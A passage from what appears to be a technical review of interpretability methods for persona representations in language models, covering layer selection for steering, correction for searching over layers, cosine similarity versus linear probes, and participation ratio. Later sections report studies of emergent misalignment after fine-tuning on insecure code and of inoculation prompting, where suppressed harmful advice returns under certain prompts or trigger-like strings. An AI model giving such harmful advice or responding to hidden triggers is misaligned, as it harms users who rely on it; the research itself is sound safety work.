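| Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

These numbers count completed blocks. Papers number layers differently, so the same number can refer to places one block apart. Cintas and colleagues call the first layer 0 and the last 31, while Robbani uses 0 for the embedding and so has 33 points in a 32-layer model.

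Fixing the layer in advance keeps researchers from selecting one because it happened to score well, but the fixed layer may be a poor choice. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compared the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with layers recommended by a score for each of five families of concepts. The recommended layer worked better for all five. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also finds that which layers work depends heavily on the concept. Researchers who steer at only one fixed layer may therefore conclude that steering is unreliable when it would have worked well at another layer.

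In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) studied seven general concepts, rather than personas, in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Each concept had 250 pairs of contrasting texts. The main peak in separation was at layer 13 for negation (27% of the depth), layer 24 for sentiment (50%) and layer 45 for credibility (94%). Reporting only the middle layer would capture the peak for sentiment but miss the other two.

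Matching relative depth also doesn't guarantee that layers in two models serve the same function. Izawa and colleagues found the turn in the persona vector 71% of the way through Qwen but 44% of the way through Llama. Henry tested the weaker idea that concepts appear in the same order in every model. Across 29 models, the median rank correlation between a model's order and the average order was 0.05, which is no better than chance. It rose to 0.43 when Henry changed the rule for choosing each concept's main peak. A grid of relative depths is a fair way to set up a comparison between models, but a difference at 50% depth may only mean that one model reaches the same stage later.

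### Regions of layers and choices made during generation

A single layer also gives an incomplete picture if a concept is distinct at several depths. Henry therefore divides the network into regions. At each layer, the separation between two groups of activations is

separation = distance between the group means / √(average of the two groups' variances),

where a group's variance is its total over all dimensions. Henry finds the peaks in this curve and cuts it at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. Each resulting region is a "concept allocation zone". Across 35 models, a concept had 2.20 regions per model on average.

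In Pythia 1.4B, texts about the order of events had one peak at layer 4 and another at layer 12 (17% and 50% of the depth). When a concept had two peaks, the directions that separated the groups at the two peaks usually differed, with an average cosine similarity between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept. A researcher who reported only the higher peak would miss a largely different direction at the other one.

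The regions are less useful for deciding where to intervene. Henry had predicted that removing a concept's direction would work best in the middle of a region, but in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, removal worked about equally well at any later layer. None of the paper's seven predictions held up, and its second version withdraws several claims from the first, including the only prediction Henry had counted as fully supported. The method also assigns every layer to some region. In GPT-2 XL, the region for causation covers the whole network, so it doesn't narrow the choice of layer.

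Directions taken from the first layer past a region are often more precise than those taken from the peak, but most of the gain comes from reading later in the network. In a companion study, Henry found that the direction from past the region was more precise in 341 of 493 cases (69%). In a comparison that controlled for depth, the share fell to 53%, which was not significant. Any rule for choosing a layer needs a similar control, since a rule that tends to pick late layers can succeed for that reason alone.

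SYNC, a method by Wicaksana and colleagues, steers towards several personas at once and chooses a layer for each persona at every token. It calculates the cosine similarity between the activation and each persona's vector, averages it over the previous 32 tokens, and subtracts a longer-running average for the same layer and persona. It then subtracts the corresponding figure for the other personas.

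Suppose that at layer 10 the recent similarity to the "evil" vector is 0.30, compared with a running average of 0.25, and the recent similarity to the "sycophantic" vector is 0.40, compared with 0.42. The changes are 0.05 and −0.02, so the score for "evil" is the difference between them, 0.07. Layer 10 now has a higher score for "evil" than for "sycophantic", although its activations are more similar to the sycophantic vector. SYNC adds the evil vector at this layer unless another layer has a higher score.

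SYNC produced the strongest steering in 21 of 28 combinations of persona, model and vector type. It chooses layers token by token during the reply, but it also steers every layer while the model reads the prompt, which the methods it was compared with do not. To separate the two effects, Wicaksana and colleagues tested a version that steered the same way during the prompt but used fixed layers during the reply. Most of the improvement came from steering while the model read the prompt. Choosing layers token by token significantly increased steering strength in only one of four combinations of model and vector type.

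Activations from different layers, such as 10 and 25, differ even under the same persona. Comparing one persona's activation at layer 10 with another's at layer 25 would therefore mix the effect of the persona with the effect of depth.

### Why the methods disagree

The layer where two personas are furthest apart is not necessarily the one where changing the activations most affects the reply. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and only the second influences the reply. If the persona vector is (1, 2) at layer 12 and (10, 1) at layer 28, its length grows from 2.2 to 10.0, but the second number halves. A linear probe might identify the persona perfectly at both layers. The layer where similarity best predicts behaviour could be a third one, because it also depends on how much the replies vary.

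Two of Robbani's experiments in Mistral-7B can be compared directly. In the first, Robbani found the attention head whose arrangement of groups best matched the surveys, for each type of demographic group. In the second, called patching, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer, at the word that gave the identity, with those from another group's prompt, and measured how far the model's answers moved towards that group's real answers. The table gives the layer with the best result in each experiment. The last two columns both use the patching data, one treating each question as an observation and the other treating each pair of groups as one.

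| Attributes | Best match to surveys | Largest patching effect, by question | Largest patching effect, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Education and income | 14 | 9 | 15 |
| Religion and party | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Race and party | 23 | 14 | 4 |
| Race and ideology | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Race and religion | 28 | 1 | 8 |

The layer that best matches the surveys is never the one where patching has the largest effect. This is partly because Robbani measured the match at the last token but patched at an earlier one. The patching results are also noisy, as the differences between the last two columns show, and none of the largest effects in the last column was significant after correcting for the search over 32 layers. Still, the clearest effect was for race and ideology, where the match to the surveys was among the weakest.

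Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found much closer agreement between separation and steering. They built steering vectors at different layers of six models from 38 datasets, 26 of them about personas. They measured steerability as the slope of the change in the model's preferred answer as they increased the steering strength, and compared it with

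signal-to-noise ratio = squared distance between the group means / sum of the two groups' variances.

The correlation between the ratio and how well a layer works was 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. With the average differences between datasets removed, it was 0.74 over all models, so the ratio also helps to predict which layers work better for a given dataset.

This ratio is half the square of Henry's separation score, so both measures rank layers in the same order. The two papers differ in what they test. Bhattarai and Alhanai report a correlation over many layers, which can be high even if the two correlated quantities peak at different layers. Their rank correlation is only 0.56 after removing dataset differences, so the peaks could easily differ. They also add a direction, while Henry removes one. Part of their correlation may arise because a longer mean difference raises the ratio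 and also changes the activations more when added.

Normalised separation is a reasonable way to narrow the search to a few layers, which a researcher can then test by steering. Raw Euclidean distance is much less suitable because it tends to grow with depth regardless of which personas are compared.

### How much a search inflates the result

When a method searches for the best layer, the highest score is likely to be high partly by luck, because it is picked from many noisy scores. If a researcher tests 32 independent layers at the 5% level and no layer has a real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true figure is lower, but the researcher may also have tried several tokens and similarity measures. With three tokens and four measures, there are 384 candidates instead of 32.

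Robbani measured the size of this effect for 1,024 attention heads by shuffling the group labels in the survey data, so that no head could have a real match. The best head's correlation still averaged between 0.21 and 0.32 across shuffles, depending on the type of group, and its 95th percentile was between 0.34 and 0.46. Searching this many heads can therefore produce a correlation of 0.35 from noise.

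Scores on the real data exceeded this standard for all six types, though the best heads' scores were still too high. The middle column below gives the best head's score on the data used to find it, and the last column gives the range from two tests on held-out data.

| Attributes | Best head as selected | On held-back data |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
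| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The selected score falls most where the signal is weakest. For race and religion, it falls by about a third to a half.

### Correcting for the search

A permutation test on the maximum shows whether the best result is higher than a search would find by chance:

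1. Compute the score at every candidate layer or head, and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the persona labels in one of the two sets of data, using the same shuffle for every candidate.
3. Recompute all the scores and keep the highest again.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled maxima that are at least as high as the original one.

Using the same shuffle everywhere preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the correction isn't as strict as it would be if all the candidates were independent. Robbani used 2,000 shuffles and found p-values of 0.0025 for race and ideology, 0.0155 for race and religion, and below 0.0005 for four other types of group. The test doesn't correct the score itself, which stays inflated.

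A researcher can get a fairer score by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and scoring it on another, as Robbani did with the four templates. This guards against choosing a head that happens to suit a particular wording. But both steps use the same demographic groups, so the score could still be partly due to luck in the choice of groups.

Splitting the personas into halves deals with that second kind of luck. Robbani split the groups at random 200 times, each time choosing the best head on one half and scoring it on the other. The splits also show how stable the choice is. For religion and party, head 16 in layer 11 was chosen in 87 of the 200 splits. For race and religion, no head was chosen more than 22 times, so naming a "best" head there would be close to arbitrary.

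Researchers who choose the layer before looking at the results don't need to correct for a search over layers. For race and ideology, Robbani found that patching layer 11 gave a p-value of 0.0020 when the layer was treated as fixed in advance, based on the earlier survey comparison. After correction for a search over all 32 layers, the same effect had a p-value of 0.066. The smaller value is legitimate only if the researcher chose the layer without using the patching results.

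Reporting every layer avoids selection altogether and lets readers see whether a peak stands out from its surroundings. With many heads per layer, an average serves the same purpose. Robbani's averages over all the heads in each quarter of Mistral-7B were:

| Attributes | Layers 0–7 | Layers 8–15 | Layers 16–23 | Layers 24–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
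| Religion and party | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Race and party | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Race and ideology | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Race and religion | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The match is weakest in the first quarter of the layers for every type, but the averages for the other three quarters are within 0.07 of one another. These averages support the claim that the match develops after the early layers, but the later ones are too close to identify a single layer where the model represents demographic groups.

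## Persona information that cosine similarity misses

Even at a well-chosen layer, cosine similarity can miss differences between personas that a linear probe finds easily. Usama and Chang saw something similar when their probes reached 97.8% accuracy while CKA stayed close to one, but CKA ignores constant offsets. Cosine similarity doesn't, so it needs a separate test. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, compared it with a probe on the same activations. (The first author is Yu Sun, not the Sun of *Personality Vector*.)

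### Thirty personas in long conversations

The researchers wrote 30 personas by hand, each with a system prompt and a short backstory. The personas vary in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area. Each one held four conversations on each of five topics, such as a hobby or financial advice, and the model replied 15 times per conversation. This gave 600 conversations for each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B). They recorded the residual stream at six layers, at the last token before a reply, and based their main results on the deepest layer (28 in Llama and Mistral, 31 in Qwen).

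They then tried to identify the persona from a single activation in four ways:

- **Linear probe.** The probe computes a score for each of the 30 personas.
- **Cosine neighbours.** The ten training activations with the highest cosine similarity vote for their own personas, and closer ones count for more.
- **Supervised subspace.** The researchers keep only the part of each activation that lies along the ten main directions in the probe's weights, then hold the same vote.
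- **Principal-component subspace.** They keep the ten largest principal components, which they find without using the persona labels, and hold the same vote.

Each method was fitted on half of the conversations and tested on the other half. For each persona, the score is the probability that the method ranks an activation recorded under that persona above one recorded under a different persona. The scores are then averaged over all 30 personas, and guessing would give 0.5.

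| Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine neighbours | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Supervised subspace | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Principal-component subspace | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The probe beat the cosine vote at all six layers in every model. Ten supervised dimensions out of 4,096 recovered 59% to 69% of that difference. Principal components did worse than the full activations, whether the researchers kept one or 50.

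Part of the probe's lead comes from how the methods are scored. The probe ranks all 30 personas. Ten neighbours can vote for at most ten, so the other 20 or more tie at zero. Comparing the full activations with the supervised subspace (0.771 against 0.909 for Llama) is fairer because both are scored by the same nearest-neighbour vote.

### Why the cosine barely registers the persona

Suppose the stream has two numbers, and the topic mostly determines the first while the persona determines the second:

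| Topic | Teacher | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |
| Bread | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |

The teacher's and professor's activations have a cosine of 0.98 when both discuss the sky, while the teacher's activations on the sky and on bread have a cosine of −0.98. Every activation's nearest neighbour therefore has the same topic but a different persona. The first principal component is the first number, which accounts for 99% of the variance and doesn't depend on the persona. A probe can still identify the persona without error by putting all its weight on the second number.

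With more dimensions, the cosine contains some persona information, but the content of the conversation drowns it out. Suppose the activations are centred and have similar lengths, and the persona accounts for a share f of their variance. Two activations under the same persona then have an average cosine of about f, and two under unrelated personas about 0. Individual cosines scatter around those averages by roughly

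scatter = (1 − f) / √D,

where D is the effective dimension of the content. If f is 0.04 and D is 20, the persona raises the cosine by 0.04 and the scatter is 0.21.

Only about 4% of the squared length of Llama's activations seems to lie in the supervised subspace that Sun and colleagues fitted on all turns together. They report that this share varied by 0.0071 over the conversation and describe the change as a relative decline of about 18%, and 0.0071 is 18% of about 0.04. Some of that share may be content that happens to lie along the same directions.

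The problem is much smaller for averages. Averaging over 100 unrelated conversations divides the variance due to content by 100, which would raise the persona's share of the variance from 4% to 81%. Comparisons between mean activations, including most persona vectors, are therefore less affected than these scores suggest. Projecting a single activation onto a persona vector also avoids much of the problem, because the researcher used persona labels to choose that direction.

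A property can matter to a network's output even if it explains little of the variance in its activations. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute two properties of its input, one simple and one complex. The network computed both correctly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the simple property explained over 50% of the variance and the complex one about 5%. In an RSA comparison, the network appeared very similar to networks trained only on the simple property and very different from those trained only on the complex one.

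### Anisotropy corrections and the sentiment comparison

The standard corrections for anisotropy did not close the gap. Centring changed the cosine vote's score by less than 0.005, and removing up to 25 of the largest principal components left it the same or slightly lower. Using Euclidean distance changed the score by at most 0.02. In the two-number example, centring can't help because the mean is already zero. The gap was also larger in Mistral than in Qwen, even though Mistral's activations were less anisotropic (random pairs had an average cosine of 0.205 in Mistral and 0.618 in Qwen).

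Sun and colleagues did not test whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations,

whitened cosine(a, b) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b / √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a × bᵀΣ⁻¹b).

In the example, whitening turns (10, 1) into (1, 1), so topic and persona count equally. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) argues that whitening is one of many possible choices of coordinates. Cain applied an invertible map to a layer of a digit classifier and reversed it in the next layer's weights. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average.

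Whitening also needs a lot of data, because it magnifies directions with little variance, including those that contain only noise. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates each layer's covariance from 600 activations and adds 0.001 to every diagonal entry so that the matrix has a stable inverse. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 600 activations would leave most directions with no measured variance, and their weight would depend on the added constant.

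The pattern did not appear in a sentiment test. The researchers gave the models 1,000 single sentences from SST-5, a dataset with five grades from very negative to very positive, and compared the results with those for the personas' five emotions. The table shows how much the supervised subspace improved on the cosine vote.

| Task | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona emotion, about 9,000 activations | +0.095 | +0.130 | +0.154 |
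| Persona emotion, about 1,000 activations | +0.081 | +0.046 | +0.077 |
| Sentence sentiment, 1,000 activations | −0.024 | +0.013 | −0.063 |

Sun and colleagues take the change of sign as evidence that the mismatch depends on the setting, but two differences between the tests weaken that evidence. On sentiment, the cosine vote was already within 0.029 to 0.091 of the probe, so the subspace had little room to improve on it, and discarding nearly all the dimensions can easily reduce performance by that much. The tests also differ in difficulty, because the sentiment probe had to classify new sentences, while the same 30 characters appeared in both halves of the emotion data and the emotion probe could succeed by recognising them.

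### Criteria set in advance

The researchers pre-registered several criteria. Those for a gap required the supervised subspace to beat both the full activations and the principal components by at least 0.05, and the results on all turns together met them. Three other criteria concerned stability from the first reply to the fifteenth.

| Quantity and allowed change | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
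| Gain from the supervised subspace (0.05) | 0.053, failed | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| Share of squared length in the subspace (0.05) | 0.0071 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |
| Persona score within the subspace (0.03) | −0.072, failed | about 0 | −0.060, failed |

Llama narrowly missed the first criterion. The failures on the persona score are clearer. In Llama and Mistral, personas became harder to tell apart as the conversation went on, although the activations stayed in the subspace about as much as before. The criterion for the subspace's share was too easy to be informative, because Llama's share was near 4% and even a fall to zero would have passed.

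The team had also planned to record activations right after the system prompt if the gain was unstable across turns. They judged that it wasn't unstable and skipped the experiment, despite Llama's failure.

A more serious limitation is that the supervised subspace did not consistently beat the cosine vote on the first reply, where most persona studies measure. It gained 0.089 in Llama but lost 0.005 in Qwen and 0.003 in Mistral. In those two models the difference hardly changed by the last reply, so it must have been close to zero there too. The large gains in the main table appeared only with all the turns together. One possible reason is that a single turn leaves 300 training activations, or ten per persona, for finding ten useful directions among 4,096.

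### What a successful probe shows

A probe has an unfair advantage over cosine similarity because it uses the persona labels to decide which directions matter. A nearest-neighbour classifier also uses labels, but only to take a vote among the neighbours. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that classical statistics has long distinguished the directions that separate groups from those with the most variance. Similarity measures and probes also measure different things. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that linear CKA, for instance, averages over many possible linear read-outs, whereas a probe tests one. A high cosine can therefore correctly describe overall similarity and still be poor evidence that the model doesn't distinguish two personas.

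It's also unclear what the probe detected. Shuffling the labels lowered its score to 0.5, so it wasn't just fitting noise. But the same prompts appeared in training and testing, as in Usama and Chang's study, and from the second turn on, the context also included earlier replies in the persona's style. The probe may have detected the wording of the prompts or of those replies.

A property that a probe detects correctly may have no effect on the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

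Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference was smaller when the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Some difference was likely anyway, because they had selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer.

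The reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Patching some middle-layer tokens changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from those tokens. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but patching them no longer affected the prediction.

A cosine similarity result should also be checked by testing whether the model uses the vectors being compared. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, trained five versions of a model that answers questions about images, each producing intermediate vectors meant to match part of the picture. The two versions with the best match, a cosine of about 0.77, were right 57% of the time, compared with 70% to 72% for the others. Replacing the vectors with zeros, noise or another example's vectors changed accuracy by about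 four percentage points at most, so the models barely used them.

### Counting the directions among personas

A single similarity value can also miss how a set of personas is arranged. Suppose four centred personas lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average pairwise cosine is −1/3. If fine-tuning moves the last two onto the first two, all four lie on one line and two pairs become identical. The average is still −1/3, because any four centred vectors of equal length have that average.

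The participation ratio, also called the effective dimension, does reflect this change. It falls from 2 for the original four personas to 1 after the move.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used this ratio to study emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave much more broadly. They suspected that such training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They compared three versions of Qwen3-235B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned on secure code. They ran 1,000 role-play prompts through each version and recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token after all 94 layers.

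At the final layer, the participation ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure version than in the original. The secure version's drop accounts for about 3.5 points of that, which leaves 7 points specific to the insecure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was only 0.52 points. Each version was trained only once, so the study can't show how much these differences would vary between runs.

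Shifts and uniform rescaling don't change the ratio, so the drop can't come from moving every persona equally towards a darker character. But the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost distinctions. If four directions have equal variance and the variance of one doubles, the ratio falls from 4 to 3.57, or 11%, while the personas stay just as far apart in the other three. Like cosine similarity, the ratio is hardly affected by a direction with little variance, so it might not visibly change if a model lost the kind of distinction that Sun and colleagues' probe found.

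Values from different studies aren't directly comparable, because the ratio depends on the number of personas. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximation which, for a study that records every dimension, becomes

1 / measured ratio ≈ 1 / number of personas + 1 / true ratio.

If the true ratio is 100, a study with 1,000 personas would measure about 91 and a study with 30 would measure about 23. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports values of 1.85 to 3.74 for sets of eight persona vectors, where the maximum possible value is 8. Costa and Vicente's comparison mostly avoids this problem because all three versions read the same prompts.

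### What to report alongside cosine similarity

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the scores of all four methods in their comparison. The supervised subspace shows whether a few directions separate the personas, and the principal-component subspace of the same size shows whether any small subspace would separate them as well. The number of labelled activations belongs with these scores because the supervised subspace helped Qwen and Mistral so little on single turns.

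The share of variance between personas is also worth reporting, because it takes one line of code to compute and indicates whether cosine similarity between single activations could have detected the persona at all. For a large set of personas, a researcher can also report the participation ratio alongside the number of personas, preferably using Chun and colleagues' corrected estimate of the ratio.

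Researchers should test the probe on held-out wordings of each persona. To claim that the model uses the information, they also need to intervene, for example by removing the supervised directions and checking whether the replies change more than they do after removing random directions of the same size.

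## Whether similar activations mean similar behaviour

In several experiments, how similar a model's activations were under two prompts did not match how similarly it behaved. Researchers who find similar activations often expect similar replies, and the best evidence for this comes from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, by Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, who used activations to predict which system prompts would bring back a behaviour that training had suppressed.

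### Predicting which prompts bring a behaviour back

Fine-tuning data can teach a model an unwanted behaviour along with the intended skill. Developers can limit this with inoculation prompting. They fine-tune the model with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the prompt out when people use the model. The model tends to associate the behaviour with the prompt and mostly stops showing it once the prompt is gone. But some other prompts can still trigger the behaviour, including ones that don't mention it.

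Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5 on maths questions in English, with answers written in capitals in French, German, Italian or Spanish. Every example had the system prompt "You always capitalize your responses." They wanted the models to keep answering in the new language, but not in capitals.

They then tried 20 system prompts on each model, including the training prompt, an empty prompt, three that ask for lowercase or ordinary text, and 12 that call for some kind of announcement, such as "Write like a royal herald." For each prompt, they collected replies to 400 questions and counted a reply as capitalised if at least 80% of its words were in capitals.

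On a separate set of questions, they recorded the activation at the last prompt token and computed two scores for each prompt. Let h(q, t) be the activation for question q under system prompt t, p the training prompt, and m the mean activation over all the training examples, each preceded by p. At a given layer,

similarity to the training examples = average over q of cosine(h(q, t), m)

similarity to the training prompt = average over q of cosine(h(q, t), h(q, p)).

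The first score uses one fixed reference, which also reflects the maths content of the training questions. The second compares two activations for the same question, so only the system prompt differs.

The table shows how well the first score predicted how often each prompt brought the behaviour back. The text column uses a separate text-embedding model to compare each prompt with the training prompt. All values are rank correlations.

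| Behaviour | Model | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |

In the misalignment experiment, the models learned to give bad advice in one narrow field, such as finance, under a prompt that asked for bad behaviour. Kwon and colleagues then measured how often the models gave harmful replies to unrelated questions. The smaller model did so 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% under the training prompt. The second activation score gave a similar pattern in both experiments.

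Text similarity probably did badly on capitals partly because of the choice of prompts. "Do not write in uppercase" asks for the opposite of the training prompt but is about the same subject, so a text-embedding model is likely to rate the two as close. A different mix of prompts might have favoured text similarity, as in the misalignment experiment. Still, other work suggests that a prompt's meaning is a poor guide to behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour often still came back when a training-time prompt was negated or its special token was replaced with English synonyms, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

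Kwon and colleagues report the layer with the highest correlation, which favours the activation score because text similarity has no layers to choose from. The advantage is probably modest. If activation similarity had no real relationship to behaviour, the rank correlation across 20 prompts would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the best of 28 independent layers would typically reach about 0.46, far below 0.90.

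The position of the chosen layers is a bigger concern. For capitals they were layers 27 and 47, at the very end of networks with 28 and 48 layers. That late, the activation at the last prompt token largely reflects the first word of the reply, which is enough to show whether the model is writing in capitals. The score may mostly detect that the model is about to write in capitals, which is useful as a warning but doesn't explain why the prompt had that effect. For misalignment the chosen layers were 16 and 32, further from the output, and the first word of a reply rarely shows whether the advice will be harmful. Those correlations are better evidence of a link between the model's internal state and its later behaviour, even though their lead over text similarity is smaller.

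### Why cosines in a narrow band can still rank prompts

Both scores use raw cosines, which often all lie close to one but can still rank prompts correctly. Suppose each prompt's activation consists of a shared component plus a deviation a tenth as long, at right angles to it. If three prompts' deviations have cosines of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 with the training prompt's deviation, their raw cosines with the training prompt are 0.985, 0.992 and 0.998. These span little more than 0.01, but they are in the same order as the deviations' cosines, and a rank correlation depends only on order.

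Noise could change the order of scores that differ this little, but averaging over questions reduces it. If the cosine varies by 0.01 from question to question, its average over 100 questions varies by only about 0.001. Every prompt also gets the same questions, so an unusual question tends to shift all the scores together and leave their order unchanged.

The ranking can go wrong when the deviations differ in length. Suppose a fourth prompt's deviation also has a cosine of 0.8 with the training prompt's, but is three times as long. The fourth prompt's raw cosine is 0.976, lower than that of the prompt whose deviation points partly the opposite way. A prompt that pushes the model strongly in the direction of the training prompt can therefore rank last. Subtracting the shared component before taking the cosine would avoid this.

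A researcher still has to measure how often the model will write in capitals at a given score, because a good ranking doesn't show that either.

### Changing what the model ties the behaviour to

Kwon and colleagues describe their results as correlational. Similar activations might cause the behaviour to return, or a prompt might produce the activations and the behaviour through separate mechanisms. Experiments that change the training can help distinguish between these explanations.

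In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) changed which prompts accompanied which training examples. In one of their six experiments, they taught Qwen 2.5 7B French and capitals together, much as Kwon and colleagues did. A small share of the examples showed only the wanted behaviour. They paired these either with the inoculation prompt or with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted behaviour, keeping the examples and their proportions the same. Training with the varied prompts made the unwanted behaviour less frequent, on average, under prompts that didn't ask for it. The prompts in the training data therefore help determine where a behaviour comes back. But the researchers didn't measure activations in this experiment, so it can't show that similarity explains the effect.

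Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, came closer to testing similarity itself. They first taught the model the meaning of a new token with about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without. They then used the token in place of the English training prompt and removed it before deployment so that users couldn't type it. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on dangerous sports advice, typing the English prompt made 32% of answers misaligned after Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method and 0.1% after the new-token method.

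They then looked for ordinary strings that produce predictions and internal states similar to those the missing token produces. These strings brought the trait back in only one setting, an OLMo model trained on sports advice. If internal similarity were enough, they should have done so in the other settings too. This doesn't contradict Kwon and colleagues, because even the most similar string a user can type may be far from the token.

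### Swapping a survey respondent's identity

The arrangement of demographic groups inside Mistral-7B partly matches real survey differences, but Robbani found that changing the group in the prompt barely changes the model's answers. To measure this, Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt, turning group A into group B. With W for the Wasserstein distance between two sets of answers,

effect of the swap = W(prediction for A, survey answers of B) − W(prediction for B, survey answers of B).

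On average, the swap moved the predictions towards the right group by about 0.004, which is less than 2% of the model's average error of about 0.37.

That percentage may understate how responsive the model is, because much of the error could be common to all groups, such as a general preference for certain answer letters. It is fairer to compare the change in the model's answer with the real gap between the groups. In one of Robbani's examples, two age groups differ by 11 percentage points in the survey, and swapping the ages moved the model's answer by 1.7 points, or about 15% of the gap. The test also covers only the probabilities of the answer letters, not the model's free-text answers.

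An instruction-tuned version of the model was only slightly more responsive. On a different set of questions, the swap changed its predictions by 3.9% of their error, compared with 3.2% for the original. The tuned version's average error was much larger, at 0.66. Still, in 64% of pairs, its prediction for a group was closer to that group's answers than to the other group's.

The table adds Robbani's patching results for all the heads in layer 11. It also compares both measures of influence with how well the best attention head matches the surveys on groups not used to choose that head. The p-values treat each pair of groups as one observation.

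| Attributes | Match to surveys | Effect of full identity swap | p-value for patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.0165 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.0194 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.0020 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.0032 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.0176 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.0026 | 0.27 |

Only the result for race and ideology remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. Patching for this type recovered 42% of the effect of swapping the whole identity, although its match to the surveys is the second weakest. Education and income has the second-best match but no detectable patching effect. With only six types, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so a moderate relationship between match and influence is still possible. But a good match doesn't guarantee influence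 through the patched layer. The model might still use information stored in several layers at once, which patching one layer could miss.

One of Robbani's controls tests whether an effect of patching is specific or just comes from disturbing the head. In all 12 race and religion pairs, patching a single well-matched head moved the answers further from the target group's real answers than patching a random head did. Robbani then shuffled the 128 numbers in the inserted vector, which kept its length but destroyed its structure. The output changed about twice as much, but in no consistent direction. The drift away from the group's real answers therefore required a coherent identity in the vector.

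The match to the surveys may have so little influence because it is too coarse to help with individual questions. Robbani fitted a linear probe to predict each group's survey answers from that head. The probe's predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own, but averaging other groups' real answers to the same question worked even better. Within a single question, the probe's ranking of the groups had a correlation of only −0.05 to 0.07 with the real ranking, although more than 0.8 was possible given the sampling noise. Activations can therefore reflect how similar two groups' answers are over hundreds of questions without showing how the groups differ on any one of them.

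### Similar persona alignment, different text

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, made the activations match first and then looked at the text. As a model generates text, its attention heads store a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in the key and value cache. Later tokens use the keys to set their attention weights.

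The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B as Nurse Reyes, a deadpan emergency-room veteran, and replaced the cached vectors in some layers with those from a run as Priya, a nervous coding graduate. Both personas answered a question about a dead sourdough starter. The table reports four measures:

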